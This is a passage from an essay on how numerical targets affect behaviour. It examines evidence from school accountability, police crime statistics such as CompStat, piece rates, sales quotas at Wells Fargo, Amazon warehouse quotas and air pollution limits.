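Test scores also leave out much of what teachers do. Kirabo Jackson (2018) studied how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected absences, suspensions, grades and repeated years, as well as test scores. Teachers who improved behaviour were often not the ones who raised scores, and their effect on behaviour predicted whether pupils finished high school better than their effect on scores did. With both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with test scores alone. A school that rewarded only test scores would overlook many of its most useful teachers. Rewarding the behavioural measures would also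 be risky, because teachers give out the grades themselves.

Neither study shows what happens to children when a school is under threat. The best evidence on that comes from Texas. Bush oversaw the state's school rating system as governor and later used it as a model for the federal law. From 1993 the state rated high schools by the share of tenth-graders who passed basic exams. The lowest rating, Low-Performing, could lead to layoffs or closure, while Recognized was a mark of distinction. Pass rates rose sharply, and sceptics suspected that the scores were inflated.

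Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, studied pupils' later education and earnings. The pass rate that a school needed to avoid the lowest rating rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and in danger the next. The researchers predicted each school's risk from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, then compared year groups in the same school under different amounts of pressure. The pressure mainly affected pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

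| Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade math on time | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The difference seems to come from the easiest way to reach each rating. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and roughly 93 of them had failed eighth-grade math. That was too many to exclude from the rating, so the school had to teach them, and its pupils took more math courses. In a typical school close to the high rating, only about 18 of 114 pupils had failed. Such schools could classify a few weak pupils as needing special education, which removed their scores from the rating. Pressure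 to win the high rating more than doubled the share of low-scoring pupils newly classified this way. Those pupils no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they took less math.

*When Does Accountability Work?* (2016), which Deming and his colleagues wrote for general readers in *Education Next*, reports that the gains and losses for weak pupils roughly cancel out across Texas, because such pupils were less common in the schools that harmed them. They suggest that governments enforce a minimum standard and stop ranking schools above it. Their method compares more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether Texas pupils would have done better without any ratings.

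### Wales stops publishing its league tables

Wales offers a test of removing a published measure. From 1992 the British government published every secondary school's results in the GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16, and newspapers turned them into league tables. After gaining control of its education policy, Wales stopped publishing the tables in 2001, while England continued. Welsh pupils still took the same exams, which mattered as much as before for their futures.

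*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared results in England and Wales before and after Wales abolished league tables. A 2013 journal version reached the same main conclusion. Relative to England, Welsh pupils lost an average of 1.92 GCSE grades, about one grade in each of two subjects, and the share with at least five good passes, which newspapers used to rank schools, fell by 3.4 percentage points. The best quarter of schools did not decline. Abolishing the tables did not measurably reduce the separation of rich and poor children into different schools, which critics had long blamed on the tables.

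Both measures fell by similar amounts, although newspapers ranked schools by only one of them, so English schools were probably not just gaming the measure used for rankings. But both measures came from exams that English schools still had a strong reason to focus on, so part of the gap could be score inflation in England instead of worse teaching in Wales. We can't check this against an outside test, because Wales did not take part separately in PISA, the main international test of 15-year-olds, until 2006.

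Wales reversed the policy in 2011, and the University of Bristol, where Burgess worked, says publicity about the study contributed to the decision. If the study is right, removing the target was a mistake that took ten years to correct.

### Did looser rules lower American scores?

No state had reached No Child Left Behind's goal of a 100 percent pass rate by 2014. The federal government had begun exempting states from parts of the law in 2012, and Congress replaced it in 2015. The new law kept the annual tests but let states decide most of the consequences.

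Ma and Lurye (2026) report in *Teens' reading and math scores have stagnated, US test results show* that American scores peaked around 2012 and have since fallen on a version of NAEP that has barely changed since the 1970s. 13-year-olds now read no better than in 1971. Miller, Paris and Mervosh (2026), in *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’*, describe Stanford data in which reading scores fell over a decade in 83 percent of school districts and math scores in 70 percent. The decline began years before the pandemic, which made it worse.

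The researchers behind the Stanford data think weaker accountability is partly to blame, Schwartz (2026) reports in *Education Week*. They rely largely on timing, since scores began to falter in 2013, just as the pressure eased. Dee and Jacob's results and the Welsh experiment make it plausible that removing pressure would lower achievement. By January 2026, some experts wanted to bring back harsher consequences for low scores, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2026).

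In *Reviving NCLB Will Not Improve Schools*, Resseger (2026) replies that schools can't make up for racism and economic inequality. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why scores rose and then fell. Smartphones are a more direct rival explanation, because they spread among teenagers in the same years. PISA scores also fell before the pandemic in many rich countries that never had the American law.

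Weaker accountability also doesn't explain well which subjects declined. Scores fell before the pandemic "particularly in reading", as the Stanford researcher Sean Reardon says in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026). But Dee and Jacob found no reliable gain in reading from the law, so ending it should have done little damage there. Weaker accountability better explains the fall in math, especially among younger children. National trends can't separate its effect from that of smartphones, which reached every state. Comparing states that kept strong sanctions after 2015 with states that dropped them would be more informative. Dee and Jacob used a similar approach to study the law's arrival, drawing on the states' different starting points.

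## Police crime figures

Researchers could check American schools' results against a federal test that carried no stakes. Crime figures are harder to check because the police write most of the records the public uses to judge them. In 1994 the New York City Police Department began using those records to manage its commanders.

The new police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced a system called CompStat. Staff counted the serious crimes in each precinct every week and mapped them by computer. At regular meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the latest figures, often harshly. Commanders' promotions and posts came to depend on the results. The most important count was of *index crimes*, a set of serious offences that includes murder, robbery, burglary and car theft. In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) cite a 2011 survey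 in which 79 percent of 166 American police departments said they used CompStat.

Recorded index crime in New York has fallen by almost 80 percent since 1990. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* credits CompStat with nearly all of the drop. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, an essay on whether Christiano's scenario could become permanent, suggests that CompStat may have done more harm than good. Clarke accepts that it made cities much safer at first, but thinks the pressure on police may eventually have made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. According to the essay, New York officers thought crime had fallen by only about 40 percent when the official figure was 80 percent. Clarke's only source for these claims is a podcast, but there is better evidence.

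### How officers lowered the count

An officer can remove a burglary from the index by recording it as trespassing. Officers can also remove a robbery by splitting it into a minor theft and a minor assault, or a theft by putting a low enough value on the stolen goods. Retired New York officers described all these methods to Eterno and colleagues, who emailed a survey to 4,069 retirees in 2012 and analysed 1,770 replies.

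| Period in which the officer retired | 1981–1993 | 1994–2001 | 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of a report changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime (1 to 10) | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of altered reports, so the practice wasn't new. In the system's early years, pressure for accuracy rose along with pressure to cut crime, and downgrading does not seem to have increased much. The large change came among officers who retired after 2001. By then crime was already low, so commanders had to improve on good figures, and the pressure for accuracy had eased.

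Part of that change may come from the survey's design. Everyone who retired in 1994 or later was asked only about the years since 1994. The last group could therefore describe up to 18 years under CompStat and the middle group at most eight, so the last group had more time to come across an altered report. Only retirees who had registered on a department website received the survey, and fewer than half replied. The survey counted officers who knew of altered reports, not the reports themselves, so it can't show how inaccurate the crime figures were.

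Secret recordings from Brooklyn's 81st Precinct provide more direct evidence. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come to the station. The department's own investigators found "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime" there, according to The Village Voice's *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed*. In 2009, before the investigators reached that conclusion, police took Schoolcraft from his home to a psychiatric ward, which held him for six days.

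Downgrading also left some crimes without a proper investigation. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002 that police recorded as trespassing and other minor offences. Nobody noticed the pattern for two months, and the attacker grew bolder. A detective found the earlier reports only after police had caught the attacker and he had confessed.

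### How much of the fall was real

In 2011 New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime reports. In a 2013 report, their Crime Reporting Review Committee estimated from the audits that the police should have recorded 619 more felony assaults in 2009, when they reported about 16,000, and 782 more in 2010. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives the committee's corrected trends.

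| Change from 2009 to 2010 | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four errors made the department look better, each by less than a percentage point. The true errors may be larger, because an audit of written reports can't find a crime that no officer wrote down, and Schoolcraft had recorded supervisors discouraging officers from writing up crimes. The committee called the audits robust, but Morganteen (2013) notes that it also asked for outside review and for officers to answer for "egregious" errors.

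Errors of this size can distort year-to-year comparisons, but they can't produce a fall of 80 percent. Suppose recorded crime drops from 100 to 20, and police are leaving out 5 percent of crimes by the end. The true figure is then about 21, a fall of 79 percent. If crime had really fallen by only 40 percent, the true figure would be 60, and police would be leaving out two of every three crimes.

Police figures show that New York City's homicide rate fell by 82 percent between 1990 and 2009, and its car theft rate by 94 percent. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring confirmed both declines using records that the police do not control. The health department's homicide count, which is based on death certificates, closely matched the police count. Insurance claims for stolen cars, which owners file because they want to be paid, fell about as steeply as police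 reports of car theft.

The evidence on assault is less certain. Eterno and colleagues point out that emergency-room visits for assault in New York rose by 90 percent between 1999 and 2006, while police reported a substantial decline. Visits for gunshot assaults rose from 224 to 514. But the police themselves counted well over a thousand shooting victims a year in this period, so most of them must be missing from the hospital figures. Some of the increase may reflect more complete hospital records. Police probably did understate assaults, but these data can't show by how much.

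### Did CompStat cause the fall?

New York's homicides were already declining before CompStat, from about 2,250 in 1990 to about 1,950 in 1993. Crime also fell across the United States during the 1990s, including in cities that did not use the system, and in Canada. Zimring found that New York's decline was about twice as large and lasted about twice as long as the national one, and he credited policing with much of the difference. But New York also hired thousands of officers and concentrated them in high-crime areas during the same years, so studying New York alone can't separate CompStat's effect from the effects of those changes.

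Other cities adopted CompStat at different times, which allows a better test. Eckhouse compared 47 large American cities between 1990 and 2013 to see whether crime and arrests changed more in a city after it adopted the system than they did elsewhere. She expected a shift towards minor arrests because a supervisor can't easily tell an officer whose long investigation has stalled from one who has done nothing.

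In her model, an officer can be idle, work on a long project that may fail, such as an investigation, or do something with a guaranteed result, such as arresting people for carrying drugs. Supervisors penalize anyone they catch without results. In an invented example, the officer values idleness at 11, an investigation at 10 and minor arrests at 7. Investigations succeed 40 percent of the time, so an investigator's expected penalty is 60 percent of an idle officer's.

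| Expected penalty for having no results | Value of idleness | Value of investigating | Value of minor arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **11** | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | **8.2** | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.4 | **7** |

Supervision makes an idle officer investigate when it is light, but switch to minor arrests when it is heavier. This switch can happen even when both officer and supervisor would prefer investigations, so hiring officers who share the department's goals may not prevent it.

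The results fit the model. Cities that adopted CompStat made at least 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offences, equal to about 12 percent of such arrests in a typical city. Including New York raises the average increase to more than 20,000. Eckhouse found no reduction in serious crime, but the margin of error was roughly 6,300 recorded crimes per city each year in either direction, so CompStat could still have prevented a worthwhile number.

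Eckhouse also tested for manipulation. Police can declare a reported crime "unfounded" if they think it did not happen, and they have long done this more readily with rape than with other crimes. After a city adopted CompStat, the share of rapes that police declared unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8 percent. The shares for car theft and murder did not change measurably, which suggests that better record-keeping did not cause the rise. Removing crimes from the count should have lowered recorded crime even if actual crime did not fall, so the lack of any fall is stronger evidence that CompStat did not reduce crime.

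Pasha's research on small and medium-sized cities is somewhat more favourable. It links CompStat to some reduction in crime, although crime trends may already have differed in the cities that adopted it. It also found that CompStat increased arrests of Black people, especially juveniles. The two studies show large harms and at most modest benefits, though neither shows that CompStat made cities less safe. Together, they are better evidence than the podcast for Clarke's suspicion that CompStat did net harm in many cities.

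### What street stops cost

Stopping a pedestrian is another kind of police work that always gives officers something to count. New York officers recorded about 97,000 stops in 2002 and 685,724 in 2011. Nearly nine in ten of the 2011 stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers described pressure to produce numbers, and each stop was visible proof of work, although CompStat did not require mass stops.

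Geller and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,261 young men in New York by telephone. Those who reported more police stops, and more intrusive ones, also had more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. Living in a dangerous neighbourhood could cause both, so the survey can't establish that the stops caused the symptoms. In a stronger study, Legewie and Fagan (2019) compared the school test scores of more than 250,000 children before and after the police sent extra officers to particular neighbourhoods, where stops were frequent. Black boys' scores fell, a loss that crime statistics don't record. The fall was larger at older ages, and Black girls and Hispanic pupils showed no clear effect.

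MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) found that the extra officers did reduce crime in those neighbourhoods, but that only the additional stops made on strong grounds for suspicion were associated with the reduction. Most stops did not meet that standard. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that the way New York conducted stops was unconstitutional. By 2017 recorded stops had fallen by 98 percent from their peak and homicides had dropped from 515 to 292, so the city evidently did not need hundreds of thousands of stops a year to keep murder down.

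### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

In England and Wales, police figures can be checked against a large household survey that asks people which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. American cities mostly lack such an independent check. Government statisticians reported in 2013 that police-recorded crime had fallen by 33 percent in five years. Comparable crime in the survey had fallen by 17 percent, so the actual fall was only about half as large as the police figures indicated.

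In 2013 James Patrick, a London police constable, told a parliamentary committee that officers were downgrading crimes and persuading victims to withdraw complaints. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police crime figures. Inspectors then examined more than 10,000 reports from the public. They estimated in November 2014 that police failed to record 19 percent of the crimes people reported to them, or over 800,000 a year. The share was 26 percent for sexual offences and 33 percent for violence. Inspectors also checked crime records that police had cancelled and found that about a fifth, including more than 200 for rape, should not have been cancelled.

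Targets were only part of the reason police failed to record crimes. The government had abolished the last national police targets in 2010, although many forces kept their own. The inspectors found pressure from targets in some places but put more blame on poor training and supervision. By 2020 they estimated that police were recording about 90 percent of reported crime. As recording improved, recorded violence rose steeply, which looked like a surge in violent crime, but the household survey showed no similar increase.

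### The Washington inquiries

Washington's police adopted parts of CompStat starting in 2002. In 2025 they suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over allegations that he had manipulated crime data. President Donald Trump cited the case that August when he took temporary control of the force, arguing that officials had made the city look safer than it was. City leaders replied that crime was already falling.

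Republicans on the House Oversight Committee questioned eight current and suspended police commanders for *Leadership Breakdown* (2025). They said in *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025) that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressured commanders to manipulate crime data and had at times directed them to do so. Smith denied it and resigned that month. The committee's Democrats responded in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that crime had dropped significantly since 2023. Crime could have fallen even if the data were manipulated.

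The police department's own 554-page investigation gives the most detail about individual officers. According to The Washington Times (2026), Captain George Donigian downgraded 360 thefts to an offence that does not appear in the public daily crime report. He admitted mislabelling crimes and blamed "extreme pressure" from senior officers. Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences but said he was correcting them. The investigators blamed Smith's treatment of subordinates for much of the pressure but did not find that she had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Thirteen officials faced dismissal, and federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

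The city's inspector general studied the department's safeguards in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). The department had closed its independent unit for checking crime reports in 2013 and never replaced it. The Washington Informer explains that users of the records system could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or any notice to the officer who wrote it. Crozier's newspaper headline, *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump* (2026), went well beyond these findings. The inspectors did not test whether the figures were accurate, and *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026) reports that they did not find fraud or intent.

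Homicides are the best guide to the real trend because they are hard to hide. By the police count, they fell from 274 in 2023 to 126 in 2025. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* reports that police officers and close observers generally accept that the city became much safer. It is unknown how much downgrading exaggerated the fall in other crimes. By May 2026, recorded homicides were down another 36 percent from a year earlier, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37 percent. Some of that rise may come from stricter recording, because the internal investigation had found that one district often misclassified such assaults.

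The police accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations but refused one part, which was to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. That comparison could reveal crimes that officers never wrote down.

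## Output pay, work quotas and sales targets in companies

Companies often get an independent check on their work without anyone ordering it, the kind of check that Washington's police refused. If a company fits a car windscreen badly, the glass breaks and the customer comes back to complain. Such complaints help explain one of the best-documented successes of paying people by measured output.

### Piece rates at Safelite

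Until January 1994 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour. Over the next year and a half, new managers moved them to piece rates averaging about $20 per piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour, roughly the old wage. Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44 percent and that profits also rose.

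About half of the gain came from the same people doing more. The fuller working paper, Lazear (1996), followed most fitters under both systems and allowed for seasonal changes in demand. A given fitter installed about 20 percent more glass after the switch and earned about 10 percent more. The other half came mainly from changes in who worked there. Turnover rose among all but the fastest fitters, who had earned nothing extra for their speed under hourly pay. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 percent, nearly all because the people who took the most of it left.

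This second half of the gain was worth less to society than to Safelite. If a fast fitter from another company replaces a slow one, Safelite's output rises, but some of that increase is the other company's loss.

Piece rates usually tempt people to rush. At Safelite, if a windscreen broke after being fitted, the fitter had to replace it in his own time, and pay for the new glass, before he could take another paid job. The company also used a system in which a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair unpaid. Colleagues knew who had caused the extra work and pressed him to improve or resign. Careful fitting was therefore no longer one of the unmeasured tasks that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, workers may neglect when a bonus rewards something else.

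Safelite could count output easily and trace each fault to a person, so Lazear did not conclude that every firm should pay this way. He did not measure injuries or strain from the faster work. Where quality is harder to observe, the results can be quite different. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* examined four plants that gave up piece rates for hourly pay or a share in the plant's gains. Workers did worse on easily observed tasks but better on hard-to-observe ones, and the firms became more profitable. IZA World of Labor's *Performance-related pay and productivity* describes an American shoe company where daily output fell by about 6 percent after a similar change, but profits rose because piece rates had required costly monitoring.

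### Counting defects in Indian mills

Measurement can also raise output without paying workers for each unit. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports a randomized trial that began in 2008 with 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. The firms had about 270 employees each and 28 plants between them. Many of the plants were dirty and disorganized. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that almost a fifth of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

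Consultants spent a month at every plant in the study, measuring its performance and recommending changes. At 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed another four months to help managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording each defect by type, tracking yarn stocks, servicing looms before they broke down and discussing the figures every day. The six comparison firms received only the first month of help.

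J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that quality defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4 percent and productivity rose by 16.6 percent. The estimated increase in yearly profits was about $325,000 per plant.

Before the trial, 93 percent of the plants that were to receive full help already recorded defects, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them. These figures come from a working paper by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), who revisited all 17 firms in 2017.

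| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with full consulting | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Comparison plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The published version, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but that a large gap with the comparison firms remained. Plants most often dropped a practice because a new manager had arrived. Wall charts and daily defect meetings often disappeared, but plants that had begun recording defects by type or servicing looms on a schedule kept doing so. The researchers could not afford to collect output data again, so they estimated labour productivity from the number of looms each worker tended. It was still about 35 percent higher than in the comparison firms, though this figure is very uncertain because the study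 covered only 17 firms.

### Finding faults and handing out rewards

Suppose a mill's log shows that one loom produces most of the broken threads, and a mechanic repairs it. If the manager instead uses the log to deduct money from a weaver's pay for every defect, the weaver can avoid the deduction by improving the cloth or by leaving defects out of the log, and leaving them out is usually easier. Goodhart's law hardly applies when the log is used only for repairs, because nobody gains from falsifying it. A mistake also does less harm in that case, since the mechanic looks at the loom before taking it apart.

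This advantage is easily lost. New York's crime maps lost it because the same figures affected commanders' careers, and employees elsewhere may start altering records if they merely suspect that a figure will count against them. Finding faults also helps only if someone wants to fix them, and the mill owners had not used their own defect records for years.

The trial can't fully separate the effect of using numbers to find faults from the effect of using them to set pay, because the 38 practices included both. J-PAL credits incentive schemes with some of the improvement in attendance and efficiency. But Bloom and colleagues had more success persuading mills to adopt basic measurement than to adopt performance rewards, and defect records and maintenance were among the practices that lasted. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from finding and fixing faults.

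### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, was famous for *cross-selling*, or selling further products to existing customers. Its proxy for a good customer relationship was the number of products per household. This was sensible, since people who trust their bank may bring it their savings and mortgage too. But opening another account for someone does not create that trust, so this was a causal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe, even before anyone cheated.

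John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, wanted each household to have eight of the bank's products and often said that "eight" rhymed with "great". Branch employees had sales quotas, and managers checked their progress through the day. Employees could earn a bonus for meeting a quota and could lose their jobs for repeatedly missing it. Managers called the yearly goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to be able to meet them.

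Some Wells Fargo employees met their quotas by opening accounts and ordering cards without asking the customer. They moved money briefly into a new account to make it look active, or entered a false email address so that the customer would not hear about it. The published count of products per household passed six. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, a 2016 estimate put the number of unauthorized accounts at as many as 2.1 million. The bank raised the figure to 3.5 million a year later, after examining a longer period. Both totals cover accounts that analysts could not confirm as genuine, mostly because customers had used them so little, so the true number may be lower.

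An internal investigator had warned the bank in 2004 that cases of employees manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and had suggested reducing or dropping the sales goals. Instead, the bank fired the employees it caught, about 5,300 over roughly five years. Senior managers took the dismissals as evidence that the problem was a few dishonest individuals.

After the scandal broke, the bank's independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The directors put most of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and whom Stumpf had called the best banker in America. Crimmins (2017), in *'Best banker in America' blamed for Wells Fargo scandal*, summarizes their portrait of her as a defensive boss determined to stamp out negative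 views of her division. The directors also blamed the bank's decentralized structure, under which the risk managers who should have challenged Tolstedt worked mainly for her. But they were judging events that had happened under their own supervision, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought their report had failed to identify the root causes.

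Outsiders forced Wells Fargo to drop its sales goals. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the quotas and the fake accounts in December 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. It dropped the goals the following month, 12 years after the internal warning.

Stumpf resigned that October, and the directors later took back another $75 million in pay from him and Tolstedt, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Regulators banned Stumpf from banking for life. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination.

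The most unusual penalty was the Federal Reserve's 2018 order barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its risk management. The Fed removed the limit in June 2025 (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). It ended the rest of the 2018 enforcement action in March 2026, noting that the bank had taken nearly a decade to fix its problems (Federal Reserve, 2026).

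### Work quotas in Amazon's warehouses

Customers want fast parcel delivery, unlike accounts they never asked for, so the possible harm from warehouse quotas falls on workers instead. Bender and Skåtun's *Performance-Related Pay* lists overwork that damages health as a known side effect of rewarding output. The threat of discipline for slow work can have the same effect.

Amazon uses scanners to track how fast its warehouse employees work. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published the results of an 18-month investigation. They calculated that the company's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. That comparison can't show that the pace of work caused the difference, because warehouses differ in what they handle and how.

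Amazon's own studies are more direct evidence. In 2020 a company team found that faster work was associated with more injuries. It recommended keeping a pandemic-era pause on disciplining workers for slowness, but senior managers refused. In 2021 another team estimated that a worker picking items from robotic shelves could repeat the movements up to 1,940 times in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury rose, but Amazon did not adopt that limit.

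Amazon replied that the investigation relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said it does not set fixed quotas, that a later internal review had found the 2020 analysis unsound, and that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States had fallen by 28 percent since 2019. The rate could have fallen that much and still be above the average. Both sides rely on injury logs that Amazon keeps, and federal inspectors cited the company in 2022 for 14 record-keeping violations. An independent check would need data from hospitals or surveys of workers.

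Legal decisions have not settled the matter either. Amazon pointed out that a judge in Washington State had rejected similar claims by the state's safety regulator. California fined the company $5.9 million in 2024 for not giving workers proper written notice of their quotas, and Amazon appealed. A few days after the Senate staff published their findings, Amazon settled a group of federal cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to reduce physical strain at its warehouses nationwide. The federal regulator withdrew most of its citations, and the settlement set no maximum pace of work.

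### Does competition correct bad measures?

In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza argues that a firm whose internal targets led it to make useless products would not survive. Ministries and police forces do not face this pressure. Managers know the risk and have good reason to watch for measures that no longer track what the firm needs. Safelite, whose profits rose when it found a better way to pay people, fits his argument, as do the factories that made more money after giving up piece rates.

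But this correction can be very slow. The Indian mills had been in business for 20 years on average without adopting practices that the researchers estimate would have quickly paid for themselves. According to an early draft of the trial paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010), they survived because well-run mills did not grow large enough to drive them out and new firms were expensive to start. Owners feared that managers from outside the family would steal, so a firm could open another plant only if it had a male relative to run it. The best-managed firm had just one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

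Profit also reflects only the losses that reach the company's accounts. When windscreens broke, Safelite had to pay for repairs and lost customers. At Wells Fargo, the first refunds of fees on suspect accounts came to about $2.6 million, or little more than a dollar per account. Few customers would notice such a loss or change banks over it. Investors admired the bank's high number of products per household, and in 2015 the stock market briefly valued Wells Fargo above every other bank in the world. Competition did not correct the bad measure and may have reinforced it. Customers may have even less reason to object when the harm falls on other people, as with the pollution from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

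Competition for employees can also make incentives worse. Bender and Skåtun describe a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which firms compete for talented workers by offering larger bonuses. The bonuses attract able people but undermine their work ethic, and no firm can easily cut its bonuses without losing staff to rivals.

In principle, workers can correct a harmful quota by leaving, which would force an employer to slow the work or pay more for the risk. This protects people who know the danger when they take the job and could work elsewhere. It protects workers less well against back and shoulder injuries that develop over months, because they may not recognize the danger until they are already hurt.

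## Air pollution limits and car emissions tests

People who breathe a factory's smoke are often neither its workers nor its customers, so they can't put pressure on it by quitting or by shopping elsewhere. Governments have therefore set numerical limits on pollution. In 1970 the US Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act and told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a maximum concentration for each of the most common air pollutants. Every county had to meet these limits.

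Air pollution limits use the concentration that fixed monitors record as a proxy for public health. The first limit for particulates (airborne dust, soot and droplets) was a yearly average of 75 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county exceeded it, its state had to write rules for every major source of pollution there, and any plant that expanded had to install the best available controls. The EPA could also withhold federal highway money. In counties under the limit, existing plants were almost unregulated. The main limit now covers only fine particles, which reach deep into the lungs, and is 9 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over three years. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* that a federal appeals court upheld this limit in June 2026.

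A few monitors measure the air for a large area. Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) reports that the county around Indianapolis had five fine-particle monitors for 400 square miles and none in the urban core, where traffic is among the heaviest.

*Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that average concentrations of the six most common pollutants fell by 69 percent between 1980 and 2019, while the economy nearly tripled. This trend alone doesn't show how much the law contributed, because industry was also changing for other reasons. Comparing counties that had to act under the limit with counties that mostly did not is a better test.

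### Infant deaths and later earnings

Chay and Greenstone (2003), in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, compared the two groups of counties in 1971 and 1972, just as the law took effect. They estimate that regulation cut particulates by about 10 percent in the counties over the limit and infant deaths by 4 to 5 percent. This implies that each 1 percent fall in particulates lowered infant mortality by about 0.5 percent. About 1,300 fewer infants died in 1972 than would have died without the law.

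Dirty counties differ from clean ones in many ways, so the most useful evidence comes from counties close to the limit. A county that averaged 78 micrograms in 1970 was much like one that averaged 72, yet only the first had to act. Pollution and infant deaths both fell noticeably more in counties just above 75 than in those just below it. Other influences on infant health, such as the parents' characteristics, did not differ abruptly at the limit. Neither did the changes in pollution and infant deaths from 1969 to 1970, before the law existed. Deaths from accidents and homicide, which cleaner air should not affect, showed no link to the fall in pollution.

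Aldy and colleagues doubt that the law could have worked so quickly. The EPA announced the limit in April 1971, and the states' plans were not due until January 1972. Chay and Greenstone point out that sales of electrostatic precipitators, which remove dust from smoke, doubled to $100 million a year in 1971 and 1972, and that a factory could have one running within a year of ordering it. Some firms may therefore have acted before they had to. It is hard to see what other than the limit would have produced a break at exactly 75 micrograms. Still, Chay and Greenstone could not find the EPA's original list of counties that exceeded the limit and had to reconstruct it from the 1970 readings.

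The results for adults are much weaker. Chay, Dobkin and Greenstone (2003), in *The Clean Air Act of 1970 and Adult Mortality*, found little association between a county's regulatory status and deaths among adults or the elderly. This does not rule out a benefit to adults, because one cleaner year changes little of a 60-year-old's lifetime exposure to pollution.

*Every Breath You Take* (Isen, Rossin-Slater and Walker, 2014) followed 5.7 million people born around the time of the change into their working lives. It compared people born in the same county shortly before and shortly after its air improved, using counties under the limit to account for national trends. Both groups breathed the cleaner air as older children, but only the later group had it in the womb and first year of life. The later group earned about 1 percent more at around age 30, mainly because they spent more of the year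 in work. Because the study covers births up to 1974, its result depends less on how fast the law worked in its first year.

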